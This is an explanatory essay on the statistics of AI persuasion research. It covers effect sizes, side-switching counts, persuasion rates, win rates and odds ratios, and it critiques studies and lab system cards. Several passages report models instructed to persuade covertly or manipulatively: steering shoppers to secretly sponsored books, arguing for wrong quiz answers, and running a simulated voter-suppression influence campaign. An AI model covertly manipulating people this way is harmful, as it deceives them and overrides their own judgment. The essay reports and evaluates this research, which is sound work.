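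Chance is a smaller part of the problem. *Simultaneous synthesis of treatment effects and mapping to a common scale* (2015) points out that sample SDs vary randomly, so dividing by them adds differences between studies that have nothing to do with the treatment. The paper offers a method for mapping results from one scale to another instead. The pooled SD is typically off by about 17% with ten people per group, but by less than 2% with 1,000 per group.

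### Small, medium and large

Researchers often describe a d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. These labels come from Cohen, who offered them as a fallback for findings so new that there was nothing to compare them with. Lakens considers the thresholds arbitrary and recommends relating an effect to others in the literature. Researchers can now do that for AI persuasion because enough experiments have been published.

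Every problem with the SD also affects the labels. The invented AI effect is between small and medium at 0.33, almost medium at 0.48 if the researchers recruit only opponents, and close to large at 0.75 if they divide by the SD of the change scores. Lakens repeats a related warning about Cohen's benchmarks for the share of variance explained, another standardized measure. Those benchmarks assume comparisons between unrestricted populations, such as men and women, so they don't suit designs that remove stable differences between people. By the same reasoning, the 0.8 threshold wouldn't suit a d based on change scores.

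Labels such as "small" and "large" also don't show how much an effect matters. Lakens gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides with a d of 0.1, which is below the threshold for a small effect but could save many lives. An attitude shift of 0.8 could have no consequences if it is short-lived and concerns an issue nobody cares about. Baguley rejects such "canned" labels and advises researchers to comment on how large an effect is relative to others. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* suggests that Cohen would probably have opposed using his thresholds in every field.

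In the invented experiment, the human persuader's effect is a better benchmark than Cohen's labels. The AI's effect is 1.8 times the human's whether the researchers divide both by a standard deviation of 27 or 12.1, but the labels would change.

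## Shares of people who change sides or act

If a campaign's chatbot raises agreement by 9 points, that figure doesn't show how many votes the campaign gained. Many researchers therefore count the people who switched from opposing a policy to supporting it, signed a petition or chose a product. These counts are easier to picture than averages, but they depend more on people's initial views, and random error in the answers can inflate them.

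### Crossing the midpoint

A midpoint crossing is a move in someone's rating from one side of the middle of the scale to the other, such as from 45 to 55. Gross switching is the number of people who cross, though researchers often count only those who cross in the persuader's direction. The net change in support is the number who cross in the persuader's direction minus the number who cross the other way.

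In the invented experiment, each group has 1,000 people, half starting below 50 and half above. If the ratings follow a bell curve and the correlation between first and final ratings is 0.9 in every group, the numbers of people who cross 50 are as follows.

| Group | Opponents who became supporters | Supporters who became opponents | Supporters at the end | Share of opponents converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
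| Control | 72 | 72 | 500 | 14% |
| Human persuader | 114 | 41 | 573 | 23% |
| AI persuader | 154 | 24 | 630 | 31% |

In the control group, 144 people changed sides although nobody tried to persuade them. Their real opinions may not have changed, since random error in the answers alone would produce a correlation of about 0.9. About seven in ten of these people started within 10 points of the midpoint, where a small difference in how they moved the slider could put them on the other side.

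In the control group, the two kinds of crossing leave net support unchanged, but a researcher who looked only at opponents would find that 14% had "converted". This is regression to the mean. Some people who give a low first rating have answered lower than they really feel, and they tend to answer higher the second time. Without any persuasion, the control group's opponents rise by about 2 points on average, and its supporters fall by the same amount.

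Noisier questions produce more false converts. If asking one question instead of averaging three lowered the correlation to 0.75, then 23% of the control group's opponents would end up on the other side, the same share that the human persuader converts in the table.

Subtracting the number who changed sides in the control group corrects for this. Of the 500 opponents in the AI group, 154 changed sides, but 72 would have done so anyway. The AI therefore accounts for 82 of the changes, or about 16% of opponents rather than 31%.

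People in control groups also change sides. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) sorted participants into those for, against and neutral on an issue. After reflecting on the issue with an AI system, 13.8% had changed category, compared with 6.4% of the control group, so nearly half of the switching in the AI group can't be attributed to the AI. The paper also reported the share of people who changed their answer on a seven-point scale by any amount, which was 30.1% with the AI and 17.4% without it.

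In the control group, 6.4% switched sides, less than half of the 14.4% in the invented control group, even though moving from "against" to "neutral" counted as a switch. One likely reason is that people can easily repeat an answer on a seven-point scale, as 83% of the control group did, but can rarely do so on a slider. The invented 14.4% may be too high for studies that use a few labelled options.

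Other studies have no untreated group whose share could be subtracted. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had 83 people discuss a topic with a chatbot that disagreed with them, agreed with them or gave both sides. Opinions changed among 59% of people with the disagreeing chatbot, 33% with the agreeing one and 31% with the balanced one. The 59% can't all be credited to persuasion by the disagreeing chatbot, since a third of the people whose chatbot agreed with them also changed their opinion. The share was 28 percentage points higher with the disagreeing chatbot than with the balanced one, but each group had fewer than 30 people, and the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 53 points.

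### How many people start near the middle

In the invented experiment, adding 9 points to everyone's rating raises support by 13 percentage points. On the divisive issue described earlier, where half the public averages 20 and the other half 80, the same 9 points would raise it by only 4, because few people start close enough to 50 to cross. If everyone's opinions clustered around 50 with an SD of 10, support would jump by 32 percentage points. (The formulas behind these figures come later, with the other conversions.)

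A high conversion rate may mean that a persuader was very effective, or that many opponents were only slightly opposed. This matters little within one experiment, because random assignment gives every persuader a similar mix of opponents. Comparing conversion rates from experiments on different issues is much riskier, because the mix may differ, and few papers report how many people started within about 10 points of the scale's midpoint.

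### The 48% result

In the debater study, AI won over 48% of initial opponents, while human persuaders won over 24 to 34%, depending on their class. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report a gap of 16.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 12.9 to 20.1.

All of these shares include any people who would have changed sides without persuasion. The paper doesn't give, in its main text, the share of control-group opponents who changed sides after a non-political chat, so readers can't tell from the main text alone how much of the 48% was due to persuasion. The control group's share was probably well below 24%, since even the least effective class of human persuaders moved ratings 4.7 points more than the control conversation did.

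The gap of 16.5 percentage points between AI and human persuaders is safer to quote than the ratio of their conversion rates. The share of people who would have switched anyway is the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the gap, but it changes the ratio. If AI converted 48% and people about 31.5%, AI appears to be 1.5 times as effective. If 14% would have switched anyway, as in the invented control group, the remaining shares are 34% and 17.5%, and AI is 1.9 times as effective.

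If half the public opposed a policy and 48% of those opponents switched to supporting it, its support would rise by 24 percentage points. The net effect of persuasion would be that figure minus the supporters who switched to opposing it and the opponents who would have switched anyway.

### A move from 100 to 98

Averages have the opposite weakness, because they weight a change at the end of the scale the same as one in the middle. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 US presidential election. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), and the conversations moved them by roughly 2 to 3 points.

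In the published peer review file, one referee pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 hasn't conceded much. The referee asked how many people had "actually switched across 50", and wanted the paper to say so if very few or none had.

The researchers agreed that movement at the extremes probably wouldn't affect votes, but they didn't count how many people changed sides. They pointed instead to a separate question about how people would vote if the election were held that day, with a third party and not voting among the options. The effect on that question was about 2 percentage points in the US. In later experiments in Canada and Poland, it was about 10 points among people who initially didn't support the candidate. The referee accepted this.

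It was a reasonable answer, arguably better than the one the referee had asked for. Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, had asked what a rating of 50 meant on this scale. It could mean that someone liked both candidates equally, disliked them equally or wasn't interested in either. A person who moves from 48 to 52 may have changed their vote, or may have planned to stay at home throughout. The vote question separates these cases, but a candidate's gain on it isn't a count of people who switched from the other candidate, because some of the gain can come from people who had planned not to vote.

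### Cutting a scale in two

Counting people on each side of a cut-off is called dichotomizing. Statisticians generally advise against it when a finer measurement is available, mainly because it discards information. With a cut-off of 50, someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as a convert, while someone who moves from 5 to 45 counts as unchanged.

This loss makes estimates less precise. With only the final ratings, the interval for the invented AI's 9-point effect runs from 6.6 to 11.4. Reducing the same ratings to "above 50" and "below 50" gives a rise in support of 13.1 percentage points, with an interval from 8.8 to 17.4. The margin of error grows from 26% of the estimate to 33%. To bring it back to 26%, the researchers would need about 1,570 people per group instead of 1,000.

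The cut-off is often arbitrary too, and it can change the result. Suppose the invented participants answer on a five-point scale by picking the option closest to their opinion.

| What counts as support | Control | AI persuader | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strongly agree" only | 8% | 15% | 6 |
| Either "agree" option | 32% | 45% | 13 |
| Anything but disagreement | 68% | 79% | 11 |

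The persuasion is the same in every row. Researchers who choose the cut-off after seeing the data can pick whichever row looks best, so they should choose it in advance. They also have to decide how to count people at the exact midpoint. For example, if someone at 50 counts as an opponent, a move to 51 counts as changing sides.

The usual reply is that many important decisions are binary. An election depends on how many people vote for each side, however strongly they feel, and people either sign a petition or don't. This is a strong reason to measure votes and signatures, but a weaker reason to split an attitude scale at 50, because nobody has shown that attitudes turn into votes at that point. When the binary decision matters, researchers can ask about it directly or observe it, and also report the average rating. If they only have a scale, the share above the midpoint is useful alongside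 the average but isn't a good substitute for it.

### The persuasion rate

A rise in support from 90% to 95% and a rise from 10% to 15% are both 5 percentage points, but the first message won over half of the people who were available to persuade. Economists account for this with the persuasion rate, which Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced in a 2007 study of Fox News and voting:

persuasion rate = (share in favour in the message group − share in favour in the control group) ÷ (share exposed in the message group − share exposed in the control group) ÷ (1 − share in favour without the message)

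In most AI experiments, everyone in the message group is exposed to the message and nobody in the control group is, so the middle term is 1. In the invented example, the AI raises support from 50% to 63%. Dividing that 13-point rise by the 50% who would not otherwise have been in favour gives a persuasion rate of 26%, compared with 15% for the human persuader.

This 26% is higher than the 16% of opponents the AI converted, after subtracting the share who switched in the control group, because it also counts supporters the AI kept from becoming opponents. In the control group, 72 supporters became opponents, compared with 24 in the AI group. That difference of 48 and the 82 additional converts make up the net gain of 130. The formula also assumes that the message turns nobody against the position it argues for. If it does turn some people against it, the rate understates how many people were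 persuaded.

The exposure term matters outside the laboratory. Suppose a campaign offers the AI conversation to a large group of voters, a tenth of them accept, and support across the whole group rises by 1.3 percentage points. Dividing by 0.1 gives a rise of 13 points among those who talked with the AI. Dividing that by 0.5, the share not already in favour, gives the same 26% as before. This calculation works only if the offer had no effect on people who declined it, and if those who accepted were as likely as others to be in favour already.

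Small errors in measuring exposure can greatly change the estimated share of people persuaded. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns where cable companies had introduced Fox News. This implied that the channel had persuaded 3 to 28% of its viewers, depending on how they measured the audience.

Some AI papers use the name "persuasion rate" for a different number. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose one to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told a chatbot to steer people toward those books, 61.2% of participants chose one. The researchers call this share the "Persuasion Rate", but it counts everyone who picked a sponsored book, whatever the reason.

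Participants choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top picked one 22.4% of the time. The share was 26.8% when a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the chatbot was told to persuade. The two chatbot groups give the best measure of persuasion because they differed only in that instruction. The effect was 34.4 percentage points. Economists divide this by the share who did not pick a sponsored book with the neutral chatbot, 73.2%, which gives a persuasion rate of 47%.

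| Comparison | Share choosing a sponsored book without persuasion | Increase, in percentage points | Economists' persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.0% | 41.2 | 52% |
| Search page | 22.4% | 38.8 | 50% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 34.4 | 47% |

That is still a very large effect. But it can't be compared with the 48% of opponents who changed their minds about a policy, because these shoppers had no opinion to change. They were choosing among many unfamiliar books, and most didn't value their choice highly. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead, only 30 to 39% in each group kept their book. Persuasion didn't clearly change that share, which suggests that people steered toward a sponsored book liked it about as much as others liked theirs.

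### Signing and giving

Signing a petition is closer to political behaviour than moving a slider is. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk with people about one of eight real UK petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form, and the researchers counted only those who finished. The increases in signing mentioned earlier, 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, are relative to a neutral conversation with AI.

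The share of people who act also depends on what the researchers ask them to do. In the second study, the conversations raised the share who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the same conversations raised the share who gave their charity earnings to the organisation behind it, instead of to an alternative, by only 6.1 points. Neither figure measures the effect of AI on behaviour in general. Readers also can't convert the increases into persuasion rates without knowing how many people would have signed anyway. An increase of 12.8 points gives a persuasion rate of 16% if 20% of people would have signed anyway, but 32% if 60% would have.

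Donations can be measured in money as well as by the share of people who give. In the debater study's last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with AI or a professional fundraiser. AI raised the share who gave anything by 6.0 percentage points more than the fundraisers did, and the average gift among those who gave by 12.9 pence.

In the petition experiments, the conversations that moved attitudes most apparently weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The first study had 15 conditions, combining five AI models with three types of conversation, and the correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. The conversations in that study did affect both outcomes, and they raised support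 by 0.15 SD on average.

These are too few conditions to show that the two effects are unrelated. If the conditions are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.47 to 0.55 across all 15 and from −0.60 to 0.79 across the eight strategies. With eight conditions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Error in the estimated effect of each condition also pulls the correlation toward zero. And the eight strategies all raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, which left little variation for attitudes to explain.

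The data make a very close relationship unlikely. The same 15 conditions were enough to detect a correlation of 0.87 between how much people said they had learned and how far their attitudes moved, and in the second study this correlation was 0.85. The corresponding correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

Comparing large groups of people who had different conversations gives better evidence. In the first study, telling the model to focus on information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but signing rose by similar amounts, 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second study, the information strategy was the most effective of eight at changing attitudes and the least effective at getting signatures.

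These correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so they don't rule out that people whose attitudes moved were more likely to sign. But further analysis suggests that attitudes moved mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who starts at 6 on a seven-point scale, stays there and signs adds a signature, but adds nothing to the average shift or to the count of people who changed sides.

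## Win rates, odds and other comparisons with human persuaders

A claim that AI "beats" human persuaders can mean at least four things. AI may change average opinion more than people do. It may be more likely to shift a given person's opinion. Judges who compare AI and human arguments may prefer the AI's. Or AI may rank above most or all of the individual humans it competes with. A system can win easily by one standard and narrowly by another.

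### How often one person outscores another

The probability of superiority is the chance that a random person from one group has a higher outcome than a random person from another. It is 50% if the groups have the same ratings and 100% if everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same SD,

probability of superiority = Φ(d ÷ √2)

Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a bell curve that lies below a point a given number of SDs from the average. The formula includes √2 because it concerns the gap between two people's ratings, which varies more than a single person's rating. If each group has an SD of 27 points, the gap between a random member of one group and a random member of the other has an SD of 27 × √2, or 38.2 points.

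In the invented experiment, the AI group finished 4 points above the human persuader's group. That is a d of 0.15, so a randomly chosen person from the AI group outscores a randomly chosen person from the human persuader's group 54% of the time. Someone from the AI group outscores someone from the control group 59% of the time.

Pairs can also tie, especially on scales with few options. If the invented participants answer on a five-point scale, the person from the AI group gives the higher answer in 41% of pairs, the person from the human persuader's group does in 33%, and the two tie in 26%. The usual rule counts each tie as half a win, which again gives the AI a win rate of 54%. Dropping the ties gives 55%, and counting them as failures gives 41%, which makes the AI look less persuasive than the human.

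A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted, especially when ties are common. If the researchers record only whether people end up above the midpoint, 52% of pairs tie. The AI's win rate is then 53% if each tie counts as half a win, and 56% if ties are dropped.

The probability of superiority compares different people, so it isn't the chance that AI would move a particular person further than a human would. Suppose the AI moves every person 4 points further than the human persuader does. The AI is then the better persuader for everyone, but the probability of superiority is still 54%, because people's opinions differed so much to begin with. If the AI instead moves one person in ten 40 points further and does only as well as the human with the rest, it is the better persuader for only 10% of people. Yet the average lead is still 4 points and the probability of superiority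 about 54%.

### AI against laypeople, canvassers and debaters

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on attitudes, people answered three questions about a policy, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes.

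The human persuaders came from four groups. The random laypeople were Prolific workers. The selected laypeople were the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament that started with 1,154 people. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions that everyone would argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

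| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in scale points | AI's lead, in scale points (95% interval) | Probability of superiority for AI, if the SD is 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 58% |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 56% |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 56% |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 55% |

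Coaching did little to help the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.6 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The 4.6-point lead therefore applies to conversations in which the AI can write faster and at greater length than the debaters.

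### Why 55% and "below 0.1%" are both right

The last column of the table uses an SD of 27 from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment, because the main text of the debater study gives no SD for individual ratings. Both studies averaged three questions about a policy, so the debater study's SD is probably close to 27. With that SD, a random person who talked with AI finishes with a higher rating than a random person who talked with an elite debater about 55% of the time. This would be 56% with an SD of 20 and 54% with an SD of 35.

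AI's win rate is slightly higher when comparing people who started with the same opinion, because much of the variation in people's final ratings existed before the conversation. AI wins 56% of these comparisons if first and final ratings correlate at 0.66, and 61% if they correlate at 0.9.

Yet Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also estimate a less than 0.1% chance that a new human persuader would exceed AI, whichever class the person came from. This result is much more one-sided because it compares the average effect each persuader would have over a very large number of conversations, not the ratings of individual listeners. In the researchers' model, these averages have an SD of about 0.7 points across all classes combined. A lead of 4.6 points is more than six times that SD, but small next to the 38-point spread between two random listeners.

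A small advantage in single conversations becomes more reliable when results are averaged over many. If an AI and an elite debater each hold one conversation, the AI's listener finishes higher 55% of the time. If each holds 18, about as many as each debater held in the first study, the AI's average is higher about 70% of the time. With 100 each, it is higher 89% of the time, and with 1,000 each, more than 99.9%.

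A campaign choosing who should hold thousands of conversations would care about the averages. The 55% figure is the better guide to how much two individual listeners will differ afterwards.

The 0.1% depends on more assumptions than the 4.6. With 18 conversations per debater, chance shifts each debater's measured average by several points, which makes a true spread of 0.7 points hard to estimate. For elite debaters, the model's estimate of the spread was zero, so the researchers substituted the 0.7 from the combined classes. They also assumed that persuaders' true averages follow a bell curve, and the chance of an exceptional persuader depends on the extreme end of that curve, where they had the least data.

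The paper also reports that the highest of its 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9. These estimates are less informative than they appear, because the method pulls each persuader's result toward the average for their class. If the true spread is 0.7 points and each person held 18 conversations, an individual's estimate keeps only about 2 to 6% of its original distance from the class average, so even an exceptional debater's estimate would be close to that average.

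The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without this adjustment. Three of the 318 estimates then exceeded AI's by enough to pass a one-sided 5% test. About 16 would have passed by chance if every persuader had been exactly as good as AI. This is strong evidence that most of them weren't as good as AI, though it can't rule out one or two who were.

AI's rank also depends on which humans it is compared with. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises the result as AI out-persuading "the best humans we can find". *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) distinguishes the typical professional from the "peak human level", and gives Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion as one example of the latter. The debater study supports ranking AI above elite debaters and working canvassers in typed conversations with strangers, but it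 didn't test anyone like Clinton talking to a voter face to face.

### "More than 3x" as effective

In the debater study's donation experiment, people who talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked with a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The first gain is 3.2 times the second, and the abstract describes AI as "more than 3x more effective" than the canvassers.

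The ratio is uncertain because the confidence interval for the canvassers' effect of 6.6 pence runs from 1.5 to 11.6. If AI's true effect were 21.3 pence, the ratio would be 1.8 with the canvassers' effect at the top of that interval and 14 with it at the bottom. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty a little, because both effects are measured against the same control group, and if that group happened to give unusually little, both would be too high. Allowing for this, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to about 11.

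The difference between the two effects is much more certain. AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. This comparison leaves out the control group, which caused much of the uncertainty because it had only 341 people, compared with 1,528 who talked with AI and 1,019 who talked with canvassers.

The ratio also compares only the donations that persuasion added, not all the money people gave. If the control group had given 40 pence on average, the canvassers' group would have given 46.6 pence and the AI group 61.3 pence. The AI group would therefore have given 32% more per person than the canvassers' group, although AI added about three times as much as the canvassers did.

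The ratio of AI's effect to that of human persuaders can rise while AI's lead shrinks. By the follow-up survey, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 scale points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio rose from 1.8 to nearly 5. The later ratio means very little because the interval for the human effect at follow-up included zero.

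### The odds of agreeing with GPT-4

One of the best-known comparisons between AI and human persuaders uses odds. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another participant on issues such as school uniforms, arguing an assigned side whatever their own view. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of higher agreement with the opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

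Odds are the share of people with an outcome, such as a final answer of "agree" or "strongly agree" with the opponent's side, divided by the share without it. Raising the odds by 81.2% doesn't mean that 81.2% more people agree. The effect on the share depends on where the share starts.

| Share after debating a human | Odds | Odds × 1.812 | Share after debating GPT-4 with personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
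| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.21 | 55% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 7.25 | 88% |

The model compares people who gave the same answer before the debate, and applies the same multiplier at each step of the five-point scale. The researchers chose it because the steps may not be equally far apart.

The study also reported the result as a win rate. GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding debates in which AI and humans were equally persuasive. This rate is the odds ratio divided by one plus the odds ratio, or 1.812 ÷ 2.812. The same formula gives 56% and 72% for the ends of the odds ratio's confidence interval.

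That formula is exact when the outcome has only two values, but it slightly overstates the win rate on a five-point scale. For two plausible distributions of final answers, an odds ratio of 1.812 gives a win rate of about 62 or 63% if ties are dropped, and 57 to 59% if each tie counts as half a win. The 64.4% therefore isn't directly comparable with the 55% for AI against elite debaters, where there are no ties to drop.

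In a simpler analysis of averages by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information was 0.36 steps ahead of human opponents, or 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with an interval from 3 to 15. This lead looks larger than the 8.2 points between newer AI models and laypeople in the debater study, but it arose differently. The working paper *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 steps away from their opponent's side, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal information moved 0.14 steps toward it.

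On a 0 to 100 scale, people's views shifted 5.5 points away from a human opponent's position and 3.5 points toward the AI's. More than half of the AI's 9-point lead came from people hardening their views after debating a human. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by arguing their assigned side. The study had no group that skipped the debate, so it measures the AI's lead over humans but not how far either moved people.

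The evidence that personal information makes GPT-4 more persuasive has since weakened. Without that information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than those of human opponents, with an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%, so the difference could be due to chance. The original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the information. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributed that result to a calculation error. The corrected difference is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, and is not statistically significant. The correction did not change the 81.2% lead over human opponents that GPT-4 had with personal information.

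### Compliance in a quiz

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, often cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) measured which of two answers people chose. Quiz takers answered ten questions, a mix of trivia, illusions and forecasts, while chatting with another person or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a computer told the persuader to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

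| Persuader's task | Compliance with Claude | Compliance with humans | Difference, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Argue for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Argue for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |

Compliance is the share of answers that matched the persuader's side, including answers that quiz takers would have given anyway. The computer assigned persuaders the right and wrong answers equally often, so without persuasion half of all answers would match on average, however much the quiz takers knew. Claude raised compliance about 17.5 percentage points above that 50% baseline, and the humans raised it about 9.9. By that measure, Claude's effect was 1.8 times as large as the humans', although its compliance rate was only 1.13 times as high.

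The rates of 88.6% and 45.7% also don't mean that Claude was twice as persuasive when telling the truth. If people working alone would have got 70% of the questions right, Claude's arguments for the right answer raised the share choosing it by 19 percentage points, and its arguments for the wrong answer raised the share choosing that by 16.

The win rate depends on whether it compares whole quizzes or single answers. Quiz takers' compliance rates had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so a random person paired with Claude complied more over the whole quiz than a random person paired with a human about 61% of the time. For a single answer, the probability of superiority is 54%, with ties counted as half. The whole-quiz figure is higher because averaging over ten questions removes some of the noise, as averaging over many conversations does.

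Claude's lead might also have been smaller in a longer quiz. Liu and colleagues found that Claude became less persuasive over repeated questions, while human persuaders did not.

### Scores from AI laboratories

AI developers have also published persuasion scores, but most of these scores don't measure changes of opinion. For the system card of its o1 model, a safety report published with the release, OpenAI (2024) had raters judge AI-written arguments and human replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The score was the probability that raters would find a random AI response more persuasive than a random human one. OpenAI reported that o1 and three other models scored about 80 to 90%, which it described as the top 80 to 90th percentile of humans. It counted scores above 95% as "clear superhuman performance".

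That score is a probability of superiority, but it compares ratings of arguments rather than changes in attitude. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 27 points, an AI would need to move people 32 points further than its human rivals to win 80% of random pairs. AI's lead over elite debaters was 4.6 points. The older models weren't more persuasive than those of 2026. They could still get a high score because judges can agree that one argument is better written than another even if neither would change their minds.

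The percentile also ranks individual responses rather than the people who write them. A model that beats 85% of random forum replies might lose to most replies from the forum's best writers, and according to the same system card, o1 did not outperform top human writers.

OpenAI no longer reports these scores. In April 2025, it announced that it would handle persuasion risks outside its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangerous capabilities it tracks. It would rely instead on rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including cybersecurity, alignment and monitoring, but gives no persuasion score.

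Google DeepMind still tests persuasion on people, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes harmful manipulation among the misuse risks it covers. For its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), 610 participants either talked with a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers told the chatbot to persuade people and offered it manipulative techniques. They measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition, and reported odds ratios relative to the flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. These odds ratios can't be compared with the 1.812 for GPT-4, which is relative to human debaters.

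Anthropic once directly compared human and AI arguments about 56 claims on emerging policy issues. The test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview instead involves running a campaign. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the evaluation, the model had to carry out influence operations, one aimed at voter suppression, on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. This measures whether a model can organise a campaign, but not whether the campaign would change anyone's mind.

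xAI reports a "win rate", but from a game between two AI systems. In MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI developed, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the word. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. But Grok 4.20 was also one of the six AI models that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues pooled, and that pool out-persuaded every class of human they tested. Its 8% shows that it is bad at extracting codewords from another chatbot, and says little about how well it persuades people.

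## Converting one metric into another

Researchers can convert one metric into another when they could have calculated both from the same ratings. They can't convert a win rate in a codeword game into points on an agreement scale, because the game doesn't measure anyone's opinion. Some conversions require only arithmetic, while others are valid only if opinions follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one.

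### The invented experiment in every metric

| Metric | Calculation for the AI group | What it assumes | Human persuader | AI persuader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale points | 59 − 50 | Nothing more | +5 | +9 |
| d | 9 ÷ 27 | 27 is the SD of the ratings, not of the changes | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Share above the midpoint (control: 50%) | Φ[(59 − 50) ÷ 27] | Ratings follow a bell curve | 57% | 63% |
| Persuasion rate | (63% − 50%) ÷ 50% | Everyone got the message, and it put nobody off | 15% | 26% |
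| Odds ratio | (63.1 ÷ 36.9) ÷ (50 ÷ 50) | Nothing beyond the two shares | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| Probability of superiority | Φ(0.33 ÷ √2) | Bell curves with equal SDs | 55% | 59% |

The third row is the one that turns a distance into a number of people:

share above the midpoint = Φ[(average − midpoint) ÷ SD]

The AI group's average of 59 is 9 points above the midpoint, which is a third of an SD. On a bell curve, 63% of people lie above a point a third of an SD below the average, so 63% of this group are supporters. The control group's average is at the midpoint, so half of its members are supporters.

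Papers sometimes report d and the control group's share of supporters, but no averages. In that case,

share with the message = Φ[Φ⁻¹(control share) + d]

Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ by converting a share of people into the matching distance from the average, in SDs. For example, it converts 50% to 0. Adding 0.33 SDs gives 0.33, which Φ converts back into a share of 63%.

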